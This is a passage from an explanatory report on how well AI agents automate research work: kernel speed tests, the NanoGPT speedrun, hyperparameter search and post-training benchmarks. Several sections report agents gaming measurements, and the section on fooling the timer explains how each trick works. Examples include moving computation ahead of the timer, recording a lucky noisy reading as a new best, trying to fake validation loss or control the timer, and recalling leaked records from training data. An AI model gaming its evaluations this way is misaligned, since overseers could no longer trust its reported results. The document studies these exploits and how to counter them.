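| Claude Opus 4 | 3.0x | 4.0x |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.5x | 16.5x |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.1x | 30.8x |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 42.4x | 60.8x |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.8x | 50.7x |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | None | 32.6x |
| Claude Mythos 5 | None | 69.6x |

The table gives Mythos Preview's earlier result as 42x, but the model's system card and *When AI builds itself* both report about 52x. The trend holds with either figure. Mythos Preview's speedup was 14 times Opus 4's in the table's earlier results and 15 times in the re-run.

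Opus 4.8 did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, though its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's. The records of its attempts show that it typically stopped after one further round of optimization and judged the result good enough. This may explain the gap, since scores on a task like this partly depend on how long a model keeps trying.

By July the original test barely distinguished Claude Opus 5, which reached 68.5x, from Mythos 5. Anthropic therefore introduced a harder version that starts from already optimized code. On this version Opus 5 averaged 14.2x and Mythos 5 averaged 8.4x, according to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5. In the same document, Anthropic reports a best result of 449x for Opus 5 on the separate kernel test. It estimates that a skilled person would need one hour to reach 4x on that test, eight hours to reach 200x and 40 hours to reach 300x.

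These multiples are far larger than the 1.2x to 2.3x that agents achieve on production kernels, mainly because experts have already worked on the production code. The tests show that agents can now do a skilled person's week of tuning in one session, but not that a lab could make its training runs 70 times as fast, or even twice as fast.

Anthropic no longer gives these results much weight. In September it did not run the automated tests for Claude Mythos 5.1, because recent models had beaten the best human results on many of them. Yet Anthropic concludes in its system card that the model is not close to replacing the company's researchers and engineers, especially the senior ones.

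### How agents fool the timer

A timer measures only what happens between its start and stop. During Anthropic's speed test, Claude Mythos Preview found a function that ran before the timer started. It moved all the relevant computation into that function, so the program did the same work as before, but the timed part only had to look up the answer. Checking only the output can't detect this, because the answer is correct.

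Anthropic checks the records of all attempts for cheating and technical faults. It excluded attempts that failed validation from the final scores, and people reviewed every attempt that got a top score. Engineers can also close this gap by creating new test inputs after setup finishes or by timing the whole program. But each fix covers a trick that somebody has already thought of, and human review is much slower than the timer.

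Mythos Preview also exploited random variation in timings. After optimizing some code for a user, it ran about 160 more experiments, most of which repeated the same code to get a faster reading. It noted a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds but recorded a reading 1.4% lower, 7.473, as a new best. That reading was about two standard deviations below the typical one. If timings follow a normal distribution, 160 repeats of identical code would produce three or four readings at least that low by chance.

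This problem gets worse when an agent can try thousands of variants, because each one is another chance for a lucky reading. A simple remedy is to time the winner again after the search ends and count only the new median. To keep lucky readings from misleading the search itself, a lab would also have to time each variant more times, which leaves less chip time to try new ones.

### Decisions the timer leaves open

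Engineers have to choose which kernel to optimize. A 10-fold speedup of a kernel that takes 2% of the running time saves 1.8% of the total, while a 1.1-fold speedup of one that takes 30% saves 2.7%. A profiler, which records where the time goes, can rank today's kernels by their share of the running time, but it can't predict whether next year's model will still use the same operation. Agents can also miss what is in use now. When a user asked Mythos Preview for a tutorial on adapting GPU optimizations to another chip, the model read the kernel's code but did not check what the production models used, and the tutorial's central argument was irrelevant to them.

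Somebody has to set a tolerance, which is how much numerical error a kernel is allowed. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in AI training, the numbers just above 1 are 1/128 apart. A program that starts with 1 and adds 0.003 twice gets 1, because it rounds down each time. A program that adds the two small numbers first and then adds 1 gets about 1.008. Real kernels reduce such errors by keeping running totals in a more precise format, but they can't remove them all. In the invented session above, a tolerance of 0.05 would have made the 8-bit kernel the winner. Whether that kernel is good enough depends on how its errors affect a model over a long training run, and testing this takes far longer than timing the kernel.

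A kernel may be faster for some matrix sizes and slower for others. *CAKE* (2026), a project that designs a compiler and kernel-writing agents together, reports an average speedup of 1.27x over four sizes for one kernel. On one size the new kernel ran at 0.94 times the original speed, so the other three averaged about 1.4x. If a model spent 90% of the original kernel's running time on the slow size, the new kernel would take about 3% longer overall. Further work raised the slow size to 1.02x and the average to 1.33x, but someone first had to notice the problem and decide that it mattered.

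A kernel that is fastest on an idle test machine may gain less in a busy data center, where programs compete for memory and network capacity. Slides from a Google talk published by LLVM (2025), an open-source compiler project, describe how Google's engineers considered using AlphaEvolve to improve the rules by which a compiler copies short functions into the code that calls them. They favored program size as a first goal because its score is unambiguous, while performance in a data center is difficult to model. So even speed, the standard example of an easy metric, can lack a quick, reliable measure for the data centers where the code will run.

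Engineers have to repair a kernel when it fails and adapt it to new chips. Both are easier when they can understand the code, which a timer doesn't measure. AlphaEvolve's solution for scheduling jobs in Google's data centers recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources, and Google DeepMind counts readability among the solution's main advantages.

Timing a kernel and checking its output can't show whether the model needs the operation the kernel performs. Suppose that attention, the operation FlashAttention performs, takes 30% of the time in a training step. An attention kernel 1.5 times as fast would shorten the step by 10%. Removing half of the model's attention layers would shorten it by 15%, but it would also change the model's output, so it would fail the correctness check. To judge the redesign, researchers have to train models with and without it and compare their losses.

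### How much work remains

Once a team has fixed the target, tests and tolerance, agents can do nearly all of the search, leaving people mainly review and release. In November 2026, Together AI, a company that rents out AI computing, launched a system in which agents rewrite kernels, producing up to 3.7 times as many tokens per GPU on one AMD chip. *GPU Kernel Optimization Gets 3.7x Boost via Together AI* (Cross, 2026) reports that an engineer must approve every change before it reaches production, however well the agents perform in testing. JetBrains, which makes programming tools and has used AlphaEvolve to speed them up, divides the work similarly. In the announcement by Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, its director of engineering says, "Engineers still own the benchmark, review, and release decision."

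None of these companies has published the hours spent on each part of a kernel project, but the reported savings suggest that tuning used to take most of them. Suppose an engineer used to spend two days choosing the kernel and building the tests, 12 days tuning and one day on review. If agents do all the tuning, each project takes the engineer three days instead of 15, so the engineer can complete five in the time one used to take. Test programs also work for more than one kernel, so the second project may take less time to set up. Review is harder to reduce, and Anthropic has already found human code review becoming a bottleneck as agents write more code.

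The benefit to research grows more slowly than the number of kernel projects, because engineers naturally start with the kernels that take the most time. After a few of those, the next candidate might take 1% of a training step, and doubling its speed would save half a percent. At that point it may be more valuable to decide which operations the next model should have, but that decision can't be made with a timer.

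## What does the NanoGPT speedrun show about research toward a fixed target?

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed validation loss in the least time. Unlike in a kernel test, contestants can change the model's design and the training method as well as the kernels, and training time is the single measure of whether their changes helped. Contestants have published the code behind their records since May 2024, so outsiders can study which kinds of ideas produced the gains and how much AI agents can add.

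### Rules and noise

*Modded-NanoGPT* by Jordan, Bernstein, Rappazzo and colleagues (2024), the contest's code repository, gives the rules. Contestants use eight NVIDIA H100 chips to train a model to a loss of 3.28 or less on held-out text from FineWeb, a large public collection of web pages. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so 3.28 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 27. The target is the loss that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, reached in 45 minutes when he reproduced GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. Contestants may change nearly everything except the streams of training and validation text, but they may not use certain compiler settings that can add half an hour of preparation.

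Two runs of the same code end at slightly different losses, so a single run at 3.279 may meet the 3.28 target by luck. Anyone who changes the training method must therefore submit enough runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that the average loss meets the target. Suppose the standard deviation between runs is 0.002. If the true average is 3.279, a contestant needs about (2.33 × 0.002 / 0.001)² ≈ 22 runs. Training slightly longer might lower the average to 3.278, which would reduce the number of runs needed to about six, but each run would take more time. A contestant who can do many runs can therefore claim a slightly faster record.

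Running times also vary between machines, so contestants time the old and new code on the same machine. In a July 2026 study of the speedrun, METR describes a contestant who measured the standing record at 86.74 seconds and the new code at 86.22. The maintainer subtracted the 0.52-second difference from the standing record's official time of 86.10 seconds, which gave a new record of 85.58 seconds.

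Even with a fixed target loss of 3.28, someone has to decide which speedrun results count. The organizers waive the statistical test for changes that only make the same calculations run faster, since these should not affect the loss. In 2025 this waiver let an error through. A contestant's tests showed that records 23 and 24, and probably 22 and 25, averaged a loss of 3.281, slightly above the target. Keller Jordan, who hosts the contest, took the blame for an earlier change to the shared code and let the records stand. Jordan was stricter about a January 2025 run that took 2.77 minutes, faster than the existing record. The run broke the rule about the text streams because it used a different tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

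### Muon and the case for contests

An optimizer is the rule a training program uses to adjust the model's numbers based on its errors on each batch of text. AdamW has been the usual choice for years. Researchers have published many optimizers that they reported were better, often by large margins, but hardly anyone uses them. Jordan argues that companies spending billions of dollars on training would have adopted these optimizers if they worked, so something must be wrong with the research. Jordan thinks the most common fault is a weak baseline, where researchers compare their own carefully tuned method with a poorly tuned AdamW.

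Jordan therefore wants new training methods to be tested in a competitive task whenever possible. The baseline is then the previous record, which rivals have probably tuned well, and if they haven't, someone should soon correct that. Jordan introduced the Muon optimizer to the speedrun in October 2024. Each step with Muon takes longer than a step with AdamW, so if better settings could make AdamW learn as much per step, anyone could switch back to AdamW and take the record. Nobody did so in the next 12 records, which seven different researchers set. This is persuasive even if you don't trust Jordan's own tuning of AdamW, as long as you believe that some of the rivals knew how to tune it and wanted a record.

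Muon changes how each training step updates the large grids of numbers that make up most of a language model. Any update to such a grid splits into separate directions, each with a strength. In practice a few directions have nearly all the strength, and Muon makes the strengths almost equal so that the others also affect the model. An exact calculation would take too long. Muon instead scales the update so that no strength exceeds 1 and then applies a formula five times, which changes each strength *x* as follows:

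*x* → 3.4445*x* − 4.7750*x*³ + 2.0315*x*⁵

Strengths of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 become about 0.70, 0.71 and 0.70. Jordan could choose such aggressive coefficients because experiments showed that the results can differ from 1 by up to about 30% without harming training.

That last finding came from quick scored runs, but much of Muon did not. Jordan and colleagues trace the use of such a formula to Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse. Bernstein had sent Jordan a draft of their theoretical paper. Several other choices came from an earlier speedrun on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, where a training run takes a few seconds. Mark Tuddenham and colleagues had proposed a very similar method in 2022, with two operations in the opposite order and a slower calculation, but it lost to a well-tuned standard method in their best test. A fast metric helped Jordan find a version that worked, but the theory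 had already narrowed the search considerably.

Muon then spread beyond the contest. According to an April 2026 analysis by METR, the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models, adopted it. PyTorch, a widely used software library for training models, now offers both Jordan's version of Muon and one from Moonshot, the company behind Kimi. Moonshot's version rescales the updates so that developers can reuse settings they tuned for AdamW. Other speedrun ideas have moved into nanochat, Karpathy's project for training small chat models cheaply. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Karpathy credits the speedrun repository with many of the improvements that let nanochat beat GPT-2 for about $73, whereas training GPT-2 cost roughly $43,000 in 2019. These examples are successes that people noticed, so they don't show how often a speedrun gain still helps in a frontier model.

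### What kinds of ideas set the records

METR's April analysis covers 77 records by 36 contributors, who cut training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes by March 2026, a speedup of about 31x. The analysis used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to classify each record by the depth of the idea behind it.

| Depth | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow | Simple use of a library, or a changed setting | Upgrading PyTorch |
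| Moderate | An adaptation that takes expertise | Increasing the batch size in three stages |
| Deep | A new idea, or a non-obvious use of one from another field | Giving the model extra stored information about each pair of tokens |
| Breakthrough | New research that others adopt widely | Muon |

METR also recorded where each idea came from. "Imported" ideas came directly from a paper or library, "adapted" ideas were significant changes to existing work, and "invented" ideas were ones whose core contestants came up with during the speedrun.

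Speedups multiply, so it is fairer to compare these groups on a logarithmic scale, which counts progress in doublings, as in the example of the invented lab. The second record, which tuned the learning rate and changed how the model represents the positions of words, cut the time from 45 to 31.4 minutes. That is 31% of all the minutes saved by March 2026, but only about 10% of the progress on a logarithmic scale. Its share of the minutes is larger mostly because the starting time was so long. The same percentage gain at the end would have saved less than half a minute.

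| Group | Combined speedup | Share of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow or moderate | 21x | 89% |
| Deep or breakthrough | 1.5x | 11% |
| Imported | 6.7x | 55% |
| Adapted | 3.0x | 32% |
| Invented | 1.6x | 14% |

The first two rows divide the records by depth and the last three by origin. The origin shares add up to 101% because of rounding.

The 89% share for shallow and moderate ideas probably overstates what automatic search alone could have found. Moderate ideas take expertise by definition, and imported ideas rely on other people's research. Record 12, for example, cut the time by 30% by moving to FlexAttention, a newly released PyTorch tool. METR notes that the tool is sophisticated but that the contestant's work was essentially migration. The contest's history doesn't include the hours PyTorch's developers spent building the tool.

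The classification also makes deep ideas look smaller by counting later improvements to them separately. Muon's own record cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, about 7% of the progress to March 2026. Two later records improved Muon and spread its computation across the chips. Crediting those to Muon as well raises its share to 14%, more than METR's figure for all deep and breakthrough ideas combined.

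Speedrun contestants came to rely more on their own inventions over time. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, when contestants were mostly catching up with published research, but about a third of the later records were inventions. The record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025, then fell 20% in three months. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that many of the improvements behind this drop had not appeared anywhere else. METR's July study estimates that a borrowed change took about two hours of work for each 1% of speedup, and an invented one about eight times as much. Even a perfectly scored task may therefore need more original research for each gain once contestants have used up the published ideas that fit.

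### One idea worth more than 70 records

Contestants kept improving the record in small steps through most of 2026. Then one entry with many changes cut it from 67.56 to 39.9 seconds, and in October *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) cut it to 6.7 seconds.

Brunborg's method uses the machine's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle, to build a lookup table from 37 billion tokens of training text. For each short sequence of tokens, the table lists what usually comes next. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. For example, a phrase from *The Merchant of Venice* may appear too rarely for a small model to memorize, but the table still contains the next word. On several such passages, a model without hints has a loss of 3.4 to 4.6, and Brunborg's has a loss of 0.03 to 0.19. Most of the total gain comes from more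 ordinary text, such as birthday wishes and advertisements.

This record is a speedup of about 6 times, compared with 5.4 times for the roughly 75 earlier records since January 2025 combined. On a logarithmic scale, it accounts for about 30% of the contest's progress since the 45-minute baseline. METR has not classified it, but adding it to the 77 records as a deep idea would raise the share of deep and breakthrough ideas from 11% to about 42%. The earlier shares describe nearly two years of work reasonably well, but they would have been a poor guide to the source of the next large gain.

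It's less clear how valuable the gain is outside the contest. The rules limit time and chips, but not how much text can be used in that time. In late 2025 the record run trained on about 0.73 billion tokens, a fiftieth of what Brunborg's table covers. A model that looks up rare passages may match another model's loss but be worse at other tasks, such as answering questions. One earlier record also targeted the test itself, saving a quarter of a second by ruling out impossible continuations during validation. A lab would have to test such a model on other tasks before deciding that a loss of 3.28 still indicated the same ability as before.

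### Comparing agents and people by cost

By March 2026, the contest's history credited four records jointly to an AI agent and a person. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate, but found them similar to a random selection of recent human records. One agent, Station, discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. The records don't show how much compute the agents used, how often they failed or how closely people directed them, so it's hard to learn much from these four successes.

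METR's July study therefore ran agents on the speedrun directly and compared their gains with what people achieve for the same money. It measures the "expenditure horizon", which a companion post defines as the largest budget at which an agent scores at least as well as a person spending the same amount. Below the horizon, an agent usually achieves more for the money, and above it a person does. If agents do better at every budget, there is no such limit and the measure stops being useful.

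The idea builds on an "apple-picking" model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR, which Iyer describes in *Does AI speed up research?* In the model, improvements to an algorithm are like apples on a tree. A robot picks the low ones quickly, while a person is slower but can reach higher. Running the robot a second time gains little, because the low apples are gone. Cunningham and Shetty estimated that agents in March 2026 could find improvements to frontier algorithms worth about one week of a professional's work, and that a second run would not add another week's worth.

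Suppose an agent finds a 1.2% speedup for $600 and then finds nothing more. If people need $2,500 for each 1%, they would spend $3,000 to reach 1.2%, so the agent's expenditure horizon is $3,000. A sensible lab would stop the agent at $600 and hand the work to people, saving $2,400 on the first 1.2%.

The $2,500 is METR's estimate for the speedrun. METR interviewed two of the speedrun's most productive contributors, who estimated that six of their records took about 142 hours. Those records gave a total improvement of 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind every record from its code and discussions, then raised the results by 58% because the model's estimates were lower than the contributors' own. Using both methods, METR estimated about 16 hours for each 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which it rounded up. The cost of each 1% stayed stable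 as the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, although one would expect later gains to be harder to find.

The agents started from record 78, at 85.56 seconds. Each had 32 H100 chips and a budget of up to $10,000 for model use and experiments over five days. METR reran their solutions more than 40 times each to rule out lucky results. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5's gain was about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8's about 1.5%, roughly what people achieve in one or two records. The six models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

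Those dollar figures depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR also left out people's compute costs, which the two contributors put at $3,000 to $4,000 each across all their records. The agents spent 70% to 90% of their money on experiments, probably wastefully. METR thinks a more efficient setup would make the agents' gains cheaper but not much larger, so the small size of those gains, only 1% to 1.5%, may matter more than their cost.

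The speedrun's maintainer reviewed these changes and judged roughly 70% of them good enough to merge into the shared code, but the mergeable changes made up only 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer particularly liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, which it found by timing its training steps. But the maintainer would reject two changes as brittle. Opus 4.8 extended training past the planned end until the loss reached the target, and GPT-5.5 stopped updating part of the model once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. The agents' work was "mostly fiddling with knobs", in the maintainer's words, and less useful for other models than typical human contributions.

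METR had already closed cruder loopholes. In early versions of the test, agents tried to control the timer, make up the validation loss or start with a trained model, so METR moved timing and validation into protected files and checked that the model was untrained when the clock started. METR also had to choose the starting record carefully, because in trial runs from record 12, Opus 4.7 recalled later records from its training data and applied them. None of the tested models showed knowledge of records after number 78, so their gains from that point were probably real discoveries.

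### Prime Intellect's longer searches

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports a larger search with a more impressive result. The company, which rents out computing power and trains AI models, used the speedrun's optimizer track. Contestants may change only the optimizer and related settings, and the score is the number of training steps needed to reach the target. For two weeks, Prime Intellect let GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 work on its idle chips. They made about 10,000 training runs, which took 14,000 hours on H200 chips, worth $28,000 at $2 an hour. Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps and GPT-5.5 in 2,950, against a human record of 2,990.

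People's ideas contributed a great deal to this result. The agents could read other contestants' proposals as they appeared, and the agents' best methods combine several of those proposals. Opus 4.7 found an important one, a variant called Contra-Muon, only because it had stopped working and then checked the latest submissions after staff restarted it. When the company required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. Staff also stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes because an agent had broken a rule or spent too long on one method.

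Some of the agents' mistakes were in research judgment. They often tested a new optimizer without first adjusting basic settings such as the learning rate, and abandoned it when it did poorly. Prime Intellect thinks they dropped some promising methods this way, including one called SOAP in the first round. Both of the final methods use SOAP for part of the model.

The agents also added components much more readily than they removed them. In one round of pruning, Opus 4.7 saved about 20 steps by removing parts that were making training worse. This qualifies Jordan's argument that a bad method can't survive in a competitive record. A harmful component can stay for some time if contestants find it easier to add something new than to test what is already there.

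Several differences could explain why these agents did better against people than METR's did. Prime Intellect spent far more on compute, gave its agents access to new human ideas, and used a newer track where contestants had presumably found fewer of the easy improvements. METR's experiment is the better test of what agents can do alone, while Prime Intellect's is closer to how a lab would use them.

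People have since reached the target in far fewer than 2,930 steps. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, a leaderboard of 153 autonomous runs by 18 models, lists a human record of 2,600 steps and a baseline of 3,290. Claude Fable 5 came closest to the human record, closing 82% of the gap between the baseline and that record.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Days used |
|---|---|---|---|
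| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 |

Fable 5 saved 280 steps on the first day and another 284 over the following week or so. A one-day test would have placed it barely ahead of Opus 5. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* contrasts these runs, each on eight H200 chips, with OpenAI's speedrun test, which gives an agent one H100 for less than a day. Tests that short may miss much of what the newest agents can do.

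The apple-picking model fits this pattern if newer agents can find harder improvements. METR's figures of a few thousand dollars apply to models that Fable 5 has clearly surpassed, at least on the optimizer track, and Fable 5's horizon is probably longer. But reproducing most of the gains in an existing record is easier than beating it, since people have already shown that the lower number is possible.

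### What the contest leaves out

Karpathy's reproduction of GPT-2 supplied the target, and Jordan and the other organizers set the rules. Contestants did not have to decide whether a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb was worth reaching, or whether eight chips was the right limit. In a lab, someone has to make these choices. The contest would look just as successful if its target were useless.

The list of records omits failed ideas, although they take most of contributors' time. One of the two people METR interviewed spent 25 hours on a record that saved 0.7%, including about 20 hours on exploration that mostly failed. Another record took three days of trying about 30 ideas, of which one worked. The same contributor spent another 500 hours or so over the year thinking and talking about the speedrun. Spread over 18 records, that is 28 hours each, more than the average of 24 hours per record that the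 interviewed contributors reported. Counting this time could double the estimate of how much human time the progress took, which would also make the agents' horizons longer.

The finished code shows little of the thought that went into it. For the record that varied the batch size, a contributor spent about 40 hours reading and experimenting before submitting a fairly small change. Opus 4.6 estimated seven hours from the code and the discussion around it. Another contributor usually starts by looking for anything odd in the trained model, such as a weight that has gone to zero, and then forms a hypothesis about it. The speedrun can score the resulting change, but not the decision to investigate the odd weight.

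In the interviews, contributors to four of the six records gave enough detail to separate tuning from the rest of the work. Tuning took about 33 of 74 hours, or 45%. It took nearly all the time on the two records that borrowed from existing papers and about a quarter of it on the two that began with a contributor's own idea. One contributor told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." This is a rough estimate from only four records, and contributors also used the score while exploring.

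## Can hyperparameters and training recipes be left to automatic search?

A hyperparameter is a setting that researchers choose before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. A training recipe combines these settings with the choice of data, the model's design and the order of the training stages. Tuning these choices took nearly half the time spent on the speedrun records whose contributors described their work in detail, and people have been trying to automate it for decades. A program can run the search because every trial ends in a score, but each trial requires a training run, which limits the number of trials.

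### Three ways to search

Suppose a researcher can afford nine runs to tune a small model's learning rate and its weight decay, a setting that shrinks the model's numbers slightly at each step. The learning rate could be anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.01. The researcher doesn't know it, but weight decay makes no difference here, and the final loss is

loss = 3.30 + 0.1 × (log₁₀(learning rate / 0.002))²

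Grid search tries every combination of a few chosen values. Learning rates of 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01 give losses of 3.469, 3.309 and 3.349. Combining each with three weight decays uses all nine runs, and six of them add no information to the other three.

Random search picks both settings at random for each run, so nine runs test nine different learning rates. If it draws them evenly on a logarithmic scale, there is about an 83% chance that at least one is within a factor of 1.5 of the best value, which would give a loss of about 3.303 or lower. Random search usually beats a grid when only a few of the settings matter, and researchers rarely know in advance which ones.

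Bayesian optimization uses the results so far to choose the next trial. It fits a model of how the loss depends on the settings, called a surrogate. In this example, a parabola through the grid's three losses has its lowest point at exactly 0.002, so the fourth run would find the best learning rate. Real losses are noisier and less regular, so the usual surrogate also estimates how uncertain each prediction is. An acquisition rule then chooses between settings that look good and settings that little is known about.

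The number of trials matters more as the number of settings grows. A grid with three values for each of ten settings needs 59,049 runs, which would take one chip about 205 days if each run took five minutes, or 162 years if each took a day. Bayesian optimization needs far fewer trials, but it has to wait for results before choosing the next settings to try, while the runs in a grid or random search can all start at once. A lab with many idle chips may reasonably prefer grid or random search, even though it uses more compute.

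### How labs avoid tuning at full size

Even nine full-size runs are too many for a frontier model, so labs tune small models instead. They can then fit a trend to the results to predict the best settings for the large model. Suppose the best learning rate is 0.008 for a model with 10 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), 0.004 for 100 million and 0.002 for 1 billion. The rate halves with each tenfold increase in size, so the trend predicts 0.0005 for 100 billion. If training compute grows with the square of model size, nine runs at each of the three small sizes use less than 0.1% of the compute of one run at 100 billion.

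A lab can also design the model so that the best settings barely change with size. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Yang, Hu and colleagues scaled each layer's initial weights and learning rate with the model's width. They tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used the same settings for one with 6.7 billion. The tuning took 7% as much compute as training the larger model.

Karpathy's nanochat project applies this idea throughout. According to *nanochat*, the project's main page, a user chooses only the number of layers, and rules calculate the model's width, learning rate, weight decay and length of training. Somebody has to find those rules first. Karpathy had tuned the batch size, the amount of text processed per training step, on a 12-layer model and got about half a million tokens. Experiments then showed that a 26-layer model does better with a million, so he added a rule that calculates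 the batch size from the depth. Fitted trends can also fail when the target model is much larger than the models used to fit them.

### Automated machine learning before 2023

Automated machine learning, or AutoML, was an earlier attempt to have programs choose a model's data, settings and design. Its most ambitious branch, neural architecture search, took off in 2016, when Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google trained one neural network to propose designs for others. A program trained each design and used the design's accuracy as the first network's reward. The search for a small-image classifier tested 12,800 designs and used up to 800 GPUs at once.

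A 2021 automatic search by David So and colleagues at Google, published as *Primer*, found that squaring the output of a standard function inside language models made training more efficient, and NanoGPT speedrun contestants later adopted the change. But in 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that random search did about as well as leading architecture search methods when it chose from the same set of designs. This suggests that much of those methods' success came from people's decisions about which designs to include.

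AutoML also changed researchers' jobs less than its supporters had hoped. Nathan Lambert, who works on post-training, was a doctoral student from 2017 to 2022, when enthusiasm for AutoML peaked. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert recalls that the hype "never translated into changing my job." Lambert expects language models to do more than AutoML did, but not enough to replace top researchers soon.

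A conventional search program can change only the options a researcher lists. If the list contains the learning rate and the number of layers, the program will never try a different way to load data. A language model can edit any part of the code without such a list. It can also read papers, apply knowledge of earlier research, and fix simple programming errors that make a change fail.

### Karpathy's autoresearch

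Karpathy built a small public test of this approach in March 2026. Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026) lets a coding agent improve the training of a small language model on one GPU, using three main files:

- A text file of instructions, which a person writes and revises.
- A training program, which holds the model's design, the optimizer, the batch size and all other settings. The agent may change anything in it.
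- A preparation program, which supplies the data and measures the loss. The agent may not change it.

The agent edits the training program and starts a run, which lasts exactly five minutes, not counting startup. The preparation program then measures the validation loss in bits per byte. Ordinary loss measures the error per token, so a model that splits text into shorter tokens can look better without predicting the text any better. Dividing the total error by the length of the text in bytes avoids this. If the loss has fallen, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it discards it. The agent runs about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight.

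Every run takes five minutes, so an agent can fairly compare a larger model with a smaller one that completes more training steps. But the agent finds the best model for five minutes of training on one machine, and a different model may be best on another GPU.

The keep-or-discard rule also keeps some useless changes. A reader of the programmers' forum Hacker News noticed that the last improvement in Karpathy's published chart was a new random seed, the number that determines a run's chance variation. If no edit had any effect and runs differed only by chance, run number *k* would beat all earlier ones with probability 1/*k*. Over 700 runs, the agent would keep about 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/700 ≈ 6 useless edits.

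A longer run of a private version did much better. Kahn (2026), in *'The Karpathy Loop'*, reports that the agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. It worked on a 12-layer model, and Karpathy then applied the changes to a 24-layer one. In nanochat's *Leaderboard*, Karpathy writes that the changes "easily translated" and cut the time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, or 11%. Five runs with the changes averaged 0.269 on a combined score from 22 tests, above GPT-2's 0.2565. These results are good evidence that the changes help as a group, though some of the 20 may do nothing.

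The leaderboard also allows a comparison with what people found. The table adds a second round of autoresearch, which Karpathy described on Hacker News.

| Main change | Training time | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 3.04 hours | None |
| Store some numbers in 8 bits | 2.91 hours | 4% |
| Double the batch size | 2.76 hours | 5% |
| Switch to another dataset | 2.02 hours | 27% |
| Autoresearch, first round | 1.80 hours | 11% |
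| Autoresearch, second round | 1.65 hours | 8% |

The two rounds account for about a third of the progress on a logarithmic scale, which is impressive for so little human work. The new dataset accounts for half. Karpathy had tried three other datasets without success before another contributor found that this one worked. In the public version of autoresearch, the agent could not have made this change because it may not edit the file that contains the data.

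### Tuning under another name?

Some critics consider autoresearch a rediscovery of AutoML. Karpathy told them that the old architecture search was "totally useless by comparison" because a language model can write arbitrary code, learn from earlier experiments and use the internet. On Hacker News, he added that an agent doesn't need to test a range of values. Most settings have a single best value with worse results on either side, so the agent can close in on it in a few steps. But Bayesian optimization also learns from earlier runs, so this is an advantage mainly over grid and random search.

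Karpathy also admitted that, without special instructions, many of the agent's changes only tune existing settings. He said the models seemed "cagy" and "scared" when a problem was too open-ended. A critic in a later Hacker News discussion argued that Bayesian optimization would have found most of the changes much faster, given the right list of settings. In his replies, Karpathy did not directly compare the two methods using the same number of five-minute runs, so the critic may be right about the tuning.

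In the second round, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in the NanoGPT speedrun's code. Along with more tuning, the agent wrote and tested new parts for the model, some of which helped. No list of existing settings would have included these parts, although speedrun contestants had already published the ideas behind them. Another commenter, who works at Nvidia, described trying several fixes for a fault in a model, each of which meant rewriting core code. An agent is most useful for this kind of work, where every candidate needs some programming before it can be scored.

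### PostTrainBench

Post-training involves more choices than autoresearch's five-minute runs because the agent must also choose the training data. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a pretrained model, a target benchmark and ten hours on one H100. The agents had internet access but no starting code or training data. They could use any method, provided they did not train on the test questions, alter the evaluation or submit a different model. The study tested four small models on seven benchmarks, for 28 combinations.

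The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2% in March 2026. The original models averaged 7.5%, and their developers' post-trained versions averaged 51.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%, so progress had been fast. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

The average gives each benchmark a weight of

*w* = 1 / (developers' score − original score)

which means that closing the same fraction of the gap counts equally on every benchmark. Opus 4.6 closed 36% of the gap overall, but its results were very uneven.

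| Benchmark | Original models | Opus 4.6 | Developers' versions | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions | 1.5% | 75.9% | 85.0% | 89% |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5% | 25.5% | 36.2% | 61% |
| School mathematics | 20.4% | 41.0% | 87.0% | 31% |
| Health advice | 9.5% | 18.8% | 43.3% | 28% |
| Programming | 12.8% | 24.7% | 71.5% | 20% |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7% | 5.0% | 29.2% | 12% |
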